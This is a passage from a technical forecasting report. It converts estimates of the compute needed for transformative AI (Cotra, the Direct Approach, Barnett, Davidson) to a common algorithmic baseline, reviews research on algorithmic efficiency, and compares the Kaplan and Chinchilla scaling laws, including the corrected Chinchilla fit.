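Cotra's median and the ceiling from the Direct Approach are both about 10^35 FLOP, partly because Cotra assumes the algorithms of 2020 while Barnett and Besiroglu assume those of 2022. Training the same model with 2020 algorithms would take more computation, so the Direct Approach's ceiling would be above 10^35 FLOP if converted to that year.

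### The procedure

Converting a requirement takes its baseline year, Y, and a yearly efficiency gain, g, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Then

requirement with 2020 algorithms = published requirement × g^(Y − 2020)

Converting an estimate to an earlier year's algorithms means multiplying it by g for each year, and converting it to a later year's means dividing by g for each year. Each year changes the estimate by about 0.5 orders of magnitude if g is 3 and about 0.8 if g is 6.

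The baseline year can be hard to identify. For the Direct Approach, Epoch AI gives two years on one page. A note describes the requirement as the compute needed "with 2023 algorithms", but the formula for algorithmic progress measures gains from 2022. The earlier year seems the better reading, because the scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper. Using 2023 instead would multiply the converted figure by g.

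Dating Kokotajlo's median of 3 × 10^29 FLOP also takes judgement. The table treats it as a 2020 figure because he suggested it as a setting for Davidson's model, which counts compute in 2020 terms. For Epoch AI's adjusted version of the Direct Approach, the five-sevenths rule has to be applied before the conversion, because it shrinks the estimate towards the size of an actual 2023 training run.

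| Estimate | Published figure (FLOP) | Baseline year | 2020 algorithms, g = 3 | 2020 algorithms, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median | 3 × 10^29 | 2020 | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Direct Approach after the five-sevenths rule | 10^32 | 2022 | 9 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^33 |
| Barnett, central estimate | 10^32 | 2023 | 3 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Davidson, half of cognitive tasks | 5 × 10^33 | 2020 | 5 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^33 |
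| Cotra, median | 10^35 | 2020 | 10^35 | 10^35 |
| Direct Approach, soft upper bound | 10^35 | 2022 | 9 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^36 |
| The same bound, read as a 2023 figure | 10^35 | 2023 | 3 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^37 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10^36 | 2020 | 10^36 | 10^36 |

The conversion matters most for Barnett's own estimate. Before conversion, his 10^32 is a thousand times lower than Cotra's 10^35. In 2020 terms, it is about 37 times lower if g is 3, less than five times lower if g is 6, and equal to Cotra's if g is 10. The different baseline years therefore account for about half of the apparent disagreement in OOMs if g is 3, and more than three quarters if g is 6.

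In other comparisons, the conversion makes the estimates look further apart. The Direct Approach's ceiling rises to between 9 and 36 times Cotra's median, though a ceiling should be higher than a median. Barnett's estimate is about 300 times Kokotajlo's before the conversion and 9,000 to 70,000 times Kokotajlo's after it. The widest gap between central estimates, the factor of three million between Kokotajlo and Davidson, doesn't change because both use 2020 algorithms.

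### Measuring the yearly gain

To measure g, researchers fix a result, such as a test score, and see how much less compute it takes to reach in later years. The simplest way is to retrain old and new models and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with open-source image classifiers (described in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in about seven years, or roughly 1.7× a year.

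Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers in 2022 to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, which is about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI built its forecasting model on this rate, but multiplied it by a factor from a staff poll to account for differences between image classifiers and transformative models. The factor's median is about two thirds, which lowers g to around 1.8.

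Ho and colleagues then applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more parameters and more data. In their model, both "effective" quantities grow exponentially with the publication date. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

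T_N, T_D and T_C are the times that effective parameters, effective data and effective compute take to double. For example, if the first two each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight. Their estimate of T_C is about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This estimate gives a g of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and is the main source for the usual figure of 3× a year.

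The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from test scores rather than loss. Old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models, so the paper combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It then assumes that a model's capability on this scale depends on its training compute, F, and the quality of its algorithms, b:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

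The value of k comes from three families of Llama models, Meta's open models, because the models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. On average, k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of 5× and 4×, while the third gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. According to the paper, the third family's result is more suspect, but there is no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the estimate would be between 4× and 5×, which is within Ho and colleagues' range rather than above it.

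*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) got about 3.5× from a different measure, time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The paper used two families of open models to estimate how time horizon increases with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and attributed the rest of the growth in time horizon to better algorithms.

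Epoch AI's 2026 review of this literature, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all training, including the stages after pretraining. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led the studies behind both the 3× and the 6× figures, says his guess might change from day to day.

| Source | What later models had to match | g | Barnett's 10^32 with 2020 algorithms |
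|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | 2.8 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 | 4 × 10^33 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | Capabilities in general | 10 | 10^35 |

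The best default for converting between 2020 and 2023 seems to be 3×, because Ho and colleagues' data cover those years. The 6× estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper mostly describes a later period, since the notable models listed there run from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, which is another reason not to apply his 10× estimate to the early 2020s.

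All of these figures could be badly off. Ho and colleagues' model assumes that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval for the 3× estimate runs from 1.5× to 64×.

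Developers differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Better training data may explain this, since Gopher's data included four million books. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a tenfold difference equals about two years of progress, so "2022 algorithms" could mean different levels of efficiency at different companies.

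### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Studies of how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that others have already achieved give much higher rates than these. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell. For each level, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 OOMs a year, or about 60×. The median slope is 16× a year, and Epoch AI lists Scher's overall guess as 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

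One critic thought the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and still got 44×, with the same median as before. The critic accepted this, but thought the method was unreliable because its individual slopes ranged from 1.15× to over 19,000× a year. The critic expected that matching a DeepSeek model from September 2025, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later. Scher also thought this thirteenfold drop was quite likely.

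Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% figure overstates the saving because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI also points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't make higher ones possible.

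A catch-up rate is the wrong one for converting a TAI compute requirement, because nobody has built TAI and so there is no teacher model to learn from. At a catch-up rate of 60× a year, Barnett's 10^32 FLOP would become about 2 × 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is twenty times Davidson's requirement for automating every cognitive task, even though Barnett is the more optimistic of the two.

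The rate at the frontier also depends on which models are tracked. The sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from the most capable models at each date, some of which became so capable by using a lot of compute. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead gives about 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×. This second rate may suit a requirement like Davidson's better, because he asks what experts could have done with the best methods of 2020.

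### Pretraining, later training and inference

Ho and colleagues' 3× covers only pretraining, so it can leave out large improvements made afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The two models score 1.77 and 2.51 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. With k at 0.168, it would take about 80 times as much compute to get the same improvement from compute alone.

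No reliable yearly rate exists for these later gains, because companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. Epoch AI lists a gain of about 10× from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, and gains of 5× to 30× from individual techniques applied after pretraining. It also lists an estimate of 3× a year from Anthropic, which the company describes as informal and does not explain. For reinforcement learning, Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, which found that the amount of practice needed to reach a given score in video games and simulated physics tasks halved every 5 to 18 months.

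These gains matter less for the table of requirements than for present-day models, because the table's baseline years run from 2020 to 2023 and reasoning models arrived only in late 2024. The Direct Approach's ceiling also depends entirely on loss, which reinforcement learning isn't designed to reduce, so a pretraining rate is right for it. Barnett's central estimate allows for any route to TAI, so the case for a higher rate is stronger there.

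Better algorithms also make trained models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year, and attributed about 3× of that to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this 3× figure with Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three numbers are close, but a model that is cheaper to run need not have been cheaper to train, so their agreement is only weak evidence about g.

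Cotra and Denain calculated that loss in OpenAI's data has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. This doesn't necessarily call for converting the estimates at a much higher rate, because the data don't show how much compute each model used. The faster fall could come from larger training runs, better algorithms or both. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, some of the algorithmic progress seen in 2026 was made in 2024 and 2025.

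### When a single multiplier fails

The conversion also uses the same multiplier for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption by replacing the multiplier with a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm needs C operations to reach a given loss, the new one needs C/f(C).

They first took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, including newer activation functions, ways of encoding word order and optimisers. Most of these had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Even with rough allowances for improvements they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100× at small scales, whereas Ho and colleagues'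 trend implies about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

Much of the difference came from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. All the improvements together come to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, when extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. The switch to Transformers and a better split between parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

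One algorithm's growing advantage can therefore be mistaken for a series of new algorithms, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes. If developers adopt an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute, and then use more compute every year, its measured gain over the old algorithm will rise every year even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

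The largest gain in the 2012–2023 trend came too early to count from a 2020 baseline, because developers were already using Transformers by then. Gundlach and colleagues' remaining factors are 3.7× for the better split and 2.6× for everything else they included, which multiply to about 10×. If all of that came between 2020 and 2023, g was about 2.1 and Barnett's estimate becomes 10^33 FLOP. Adding their rough figures for better data (up to 3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (up to 1.7×) would raise g to about 3.6. So 3× still looks reasonable for those years, though for different reasons than the original ones.

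Better data may account for the largest part of the improvement in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient and newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 1.9× a year. Methods alone come to about 1.2× a year, or slightly less than 2× over three years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a rate of about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.

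It therefore matters whether "2020 algorithms" includes 2020 data, but most of the forecasters never said. It is also doubtful that gains from data carry over to enormous training runs. Much of the improvement comes from filtering out poor text, but the Direct Approach's default case needs about 5 × 10^18 tokens, and a developer who needs that much text can't discard much of it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that larger datasets may force developers to accept lower-quality data.

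Epoch AI finds the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues report plausible but objects to how far they extrapolate. Their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, but their conclusions are about runs roughly five orders of magnitude larger. The answer is also sensitive to small changes. An earlier version of the paper implied a total gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3,360× at about 10^22 in the revised version, and the larger training run explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than algorithms that need scale.

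Another critic objected that the experiments covered only six innovations. The critic listed about fifteen others that recent Chinese models use, one of which saves about half of the compute by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers only progress up to 2023. That is enough for the conversions here, but it leaves open how fast algorithms have improved since then.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect on companies' own measurements is probably small. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the gain is about 3×. Comparing both sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale might give 2.5× instead. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that frequent measurement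 helps because compute doesn't grow much between models.

Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving its own software without more chips, so he wants to hold compute at its present level. To convert a training requirement, though, we need to know how much better the algorithms are at the amount of compute required. Suppose the algorithms of 2023 were ten times better than those of 2020 at 10^22 FLOP, and that this advantage grew by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in compute. At 10^32 FLOP, they would be over 90 times better, and Barnett's estimate would become about 9 × 10^33 FLOP instead of the 10^33 that a constant tenfold advantage would give. If the advantage shrank with scale, the correction would be smaller than 10×. Nobody has trained a model near that size, and Ho and colleagues found that statistical models with changing exponents fitted their data almost as well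 as the constant rate they chose.

The number of years elapsed may also be the wrong basis for the conversion. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. If compute grew half as fast in logarithmic terms, a g of 3.5 would fall to about 1.9. This makes little difference for 2020 to 2023, because the growth has already happened and the measured rates include it. For a conversion to a future year, g would depend on how much compute researchers had in the meantime.

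## Comparing model size and training data

As published, Cotra's median and the default case of Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach both come to about 10^35 FLOP, but they describe very different training runs. Cotra starts with a model of about 3 × 10^14 parameters and works out how much data it needs. Barnett and Besiroglu start with a target loss and solve for model size and data together, which gives about 4 × 10^15 parameters and 5 × 10^18 tokens.

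The difference became important in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been training language models on far too little data for their size. The finding raises the estimate based on a fixed model size, because training that model takes more computation, and lowers the estimate based on a fixed loss, which takes less computation to reach.

### Synapses and parameters

Cotra estimated the number of parameters by taking her distribution for the model's computation per subjective second and shifting it down by one and a half orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. The result was close to the number of synapses.

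The two lines of reasoning behind this match both depend on the number of synapses in the brain. If the brain had ten times as many, the estimate of its computation from Carlsmith's method of counting signals would rise tenfold, Cotra's parameter count would rise with it, and the two would still match. The match mainly reflects similar assumptions about the computation per connection: 0.1 to 200 FLOP per second for a synapse and 0.1 to 1,000 for a parameter.

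The brain is also a poor guide to how a model should divide its compute between parameters and data. Someone who read nonstop for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would read roughly 5 × 10^9 tokens, or one token for every 60,000 parameters in Cotra's model. The usual rule for language models is now 20 tokens for every parameter. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than a million, though the comparison is crude because people also learn from seeing, hearing and acting.

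A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by Cotra, suggested that evolution may have added synapses where an AI developer would add data. Doubling the data an animal learns from would require doubling its lifespan or the rate at which its neurons take in information, and both are close to hard limits. If so, a network with enough training data could match the brain with many fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

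Sparse models make the analogy harder to apply. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the model doesn't use most of its parameters for that token. Cotra mentions one such model, GShard, as an exception to the usual ratio of computation to parameters. The brain resembles these models in that most synapses are inactive at any given moment.

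Suppose a model uses a tenth of its parameters on each token. Matching the brain could mean having Cotra's amount of computation or her number of parameters, and the data the model needs could depend on all of its parameters or only on the active ones. With her exponent of 0.8, these assumptions change the training compute as follows.

| Kept at Cotra's value | Data depends on all parameters | Data depends on active parameters |
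|---|---|---|
| Computation per subjective second | 6.3 times more | No change |
| Total number of parameters | 10 times less | 63 times less |

These answers differ by a factor of up to 400, and the biological analogy gives no reason to prefer one of them. There is some evidence that sparsity helps less in very large models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, cite a study that found diminishing benefits from adding experts as models grew. But they note that the study trained all its models on the same number of tokens, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

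The Direct Approach never compares a model's size with the brain's, so the first question doesn't affect its estimate. The estimate does depend on whether its scaling law fits the kind of model developers will build, and that law comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

### Two rules for dividing a budget

The older advice on dividing compute between model size and training data comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that developers should use most of any increase in compute for a larger model. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the number of tokens as only C^0.27. Developers followed this pattern for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens.

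Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes at the same compute budget, and fitted the formula for loss that the Direct Approach uses. In all three estimates, the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew at roughly equal rates as the compute budget increased.

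| Source | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× parameters, 1.9× tokens |
| Hoffmann, fixed model sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× parameters, 3.2× tokens |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× parameters, 3.2× tokens |
| Hoffmann, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× parameters, 3.5× tokens |

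"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its result on how to balance model size and training data by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The 20-to-1 rule comes from Chinchilla's ratio of 1.4 trillion training tokens to 70 billion parameters.

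Cotra assumes that training data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. This is close to the power of 0.74 that Kaplan and colleagues found was needed to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. Their rule for using compute most efficiently implies a power of only about 0.37, which means much less data for large models. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, that rule gives about 4 × 10^12 tokens, while Cotra's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points.

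Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their two rules for how much training data to use conflict. A developer who followed the rule for compute-efficient training would eventually have too little data to prevent overfitting. The researchers expected their scaling laws to break down at around 10^12 parameters or earlier, give or take an order of magnitude. A brain-sized model would be 300 times larger than that.

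### Why the studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so when they evaluated a model partway through, its learning rate had not been fully reduced. This made short training runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's were below 100 million.

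Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup, then changed one thing at a time. Their starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. The 0.73 figure came from a later adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step.

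| Cumulative change to the setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count of computation, so they missed about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Their warmup was so long that small models had to train on extra tokens to complete it, which made those models appear to need more data than they did.

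Porian and colleagues found that matching the learning rate decay to each run barely changed the exponent, and their final setup agreed with Hoffmann's result without any decay. They therefore reject Hoffmann's explanation but confirm the scaling law.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion without training large models. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.6 billion, the range Kaplan had studied. Like Kaplan, they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. The simulated models gave an exponent close to 0.73, even though the formula implies that model size and training data should grow roughly equally at large scale.

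Both reconciliations trace most of the disagreement to small models and to what the researchers counted, which is a good reason to prefer Hoffmann's rule at the sizes that matter here. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also perturbed the original analysis and found that the rule still held.

The rule is much less certain for far larger models. Hoffmann's largest model had 16 billion parameters, and Cotra's has nearly 20,000 times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets, which would put the right ratio for a brain-sized model above 20. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

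### One discovery, opposite effects

For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the 20-to-1 rule gives 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times the 6.5 × 10^14 data points from Cotra's formula. If the rule also holds for longer horizons, all three of her anchors based on a brain-sized network rise by nearly one order of magnitude. Under the same four-OOM approximation as before, her combined median then rises about sixfold, from her rounded figure of 10^35 FLOP to around 6 × 10^35 FLOP.

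The two rules give the same amount of data at about 4 billion parameters, and the new rule gives less below that. The genome anchor has 750 million parameters, so it needs about 30% less computation under the new rule. The increase for the other anchors could be much larger than ninefold if Cotra's model used the data rule in the replica described earlier. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, that rule gives about 1.5 × 10^13 data points, 1/400 as many as the new rule gives.

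When Hoffmann's paper appeared, the researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments on nostalgebraist's post about it that data now seemed to grow in direct proportion to parameters. A model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. He thought this would push back TAI forecasts by a few years for anyone who relied on Cotra's anchors.

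Kokotajlo replied that the paper should bring TAI closer, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but explained why Cotra's framework instead pushes TAI further away. The framework estimates when developers can afford a model that uses as much compute to run as a brain. This fixes the number of parameters and ignores how much better models of that size become. Kokotajlo's answer was to lower the estimate of how many parameters TAI needs.

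The worked example in the table shows both effects for a language model. It uses the 6ND rule for computation and a corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, described below, for loss.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's size and data | 3 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 0.0124 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Cotra's size, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 0.0080 | 1.1 × 10^31 |
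| Cheapest run with the first run's loss | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 0.0124 | 9 × 10^29 |

Keeping the model size fixed means training takes nine times as much computation but produces a better model. With the default slowdown factor, that model's writing would pass for human for about 12,000 tokens instead of 7,500. Keeping the loss fixed means training takes about 25% less computation, with a model roughly a third of the size.

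Discovering a better way to train can't increase the compute needed to train transformative AI. If a brain-sized network trained on 6.5 × 10^14 data points would have been transformative before 2022, it still would be. The ninefold increase is therefore justified only for someone who thinks Cotra underestimated the data a network of that size needs to match a brain. Hoffmann's experiments show that developers can get a lower loss by dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data, not that Cotra's data estimate was too low.

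For a fixed loss, the saving depends on how inefficiently the old split used the budget. Matching Gopher's loss with the best split would take about half of Gopher's compute. At the scale of the Direct Approach, the saving is much larger because Kaplan's rule adds data so slowly. Under the corrected formula, no model can reach the default loss with fewer than about 3 × 10^15 tokens, and a model trained by Kaplan's rule wouldn't get that many until the budget passed 10^38 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu used Hoffmann's law from the start, so their published figure already includes this saving.

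### A corrected fit

Their figure also includes an error in Hoffmann's formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a group that includes both authors of the Direct Approach, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240:

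L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The data exponent makes the most difference, because Hoffmann's published version has 0.28 instead of 0.366. Rounding caused part of the error (the paper's source file gives 0.2849), but more of it came from the fitting program stopping before it had found the best values, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

Two other signs had suggested that the published formula was wrong. It gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but Hoffmann's other two methods give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that obtaining them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the plausible range at 4 to 40 for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

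For the Direct Approach, the correction matters far more than these ratios suggest, because the estimate extrapolates the formula so far. The default case needs a reducible loss of about 0.0044. Dividing that between parameters and data in the cheapest way gives

N = (482 / 0.00228)^(1/0.348) ≈ 2 × 10^15 parameters

D = (2085 / 0.00217)^(1/0.366) ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 tokens

C = 6 × N × D ≈ 3 × 10^32 FLOP

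The estimated computation needed for training is about 400 times lower than before. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the training data, which is 200 times smaller, while the model is half the size.

| Formula | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^18 | 1,100 | 10^35 |
| Hoffmann, without rounding | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 | 540 | 6 × 10^34 |
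| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 11 | 3 × 10^32 |
| The same, with the five excluded runs | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 0.7 | 10^31 |

When Convergence Analysis reran the notebook, the estimate fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, a slightly smaller drop from a higher starting point. With a stricter target, the hand calculation gives 10^36 FLOP using the published formula and about 2 × 10^33 using the corrected one. The hand calculation and the rerun agree to within an order of magnitude, and the remaining difference may come from rounding or the notebook's other settings.

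The corrected formula is clearly better. It fits the recovered data more closely and agrees with Hoffmann's other methods, and the original team has explained the error. But the answer is still imprecise. Including the five excluded runs lowers the requirement by another factor of 20, even though Besiroglu and colleagues found that those runs made little difference to their conclusions about Chinchilla. The losses they read from the chart were accurate only to about 0.01, more than twice the default target, and the standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03, about seven times the target.

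The formula's structure is another source of error. It adds separate penalties for too few parameters and too little data, but researchers have since questioned whether these are independent. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking the two penalties. On one set of training runs, this more than halved the error in extrapolating to larger datasets, but reduced the error for the farthest extrapolation by only about 6%. The estimates in this report extrapolate much farther than that.

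The correction makes the forecast slightly less sensitive to the guesses about human judges. Halving the divergence now takes about 50 times as much compute instead of 90, so the standard deviation due to those guesses shrinks from about seven orders of magnitude to six. Applying Epoch AI's five-sevenths rule to the new ceiling gives a central estimate of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32. Barnett based his own estimate of 10^32 on the old ceiling, so the same reasoning would now give him a lower figure.

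It also brings the two methods, which had appeared to agree, into conflict. Converted to 2020 algorithms at 3× a year, the new upper bound is about 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP, 40 times below Cotra's median before any change to her data rule.

The correction has, however, made the two models more alike. Before it, the Direct Approach's model had 13 times as many parameters as Cotra's and about 800 times the data that the 20-to-1 rule would give hers. It now has about seven times the parameters and four times the data.

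### Training past the optimum

Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

Under the corrected formula, a model a third of the optimal size can reach the same loss with about six times the tokens and twice the training compute, and each token then takes a third as much compute to generate. But a model smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size can't reach that loss with any amount of data.

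In the default case of the Direct Approach, that limit is about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the same as Cotra's figure. A model of that size would get very close to the default loss with unlimited data but never reach it. A model twice as large could reach it with about 2 × 10^17 tokens, or 360 per parameter, using about 8 × 10^32 FLOP, less than three times the minimum. The match with Cotra's brain-based figure is a coincidence as far as anyone knows, and different guesses about human judges would remove it.

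The Direct Approach estimates the smallest amount of compute that reaches the target, so long training doesn't change its figure. But a developer who planned to run millions of copies might choose to use several times more compute for training. Long training also makes scaling laws harder to apply. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then tested them at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained only 50%.

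Training smaller models on extra data weakens the idea, used in Cotra's method, that ability determines a model's size. Cotra expected researchers to limit parameters to save data, but developers now use more data so that they can keep models small. A model's size therefore partly reflects how often they expect to run it. Training a brain-sized model on 200 tokens per parameter would take ten times as much computation as training it on 20, but developers might do so only because they wanted a better model than 20 tokens per parameter would produce.

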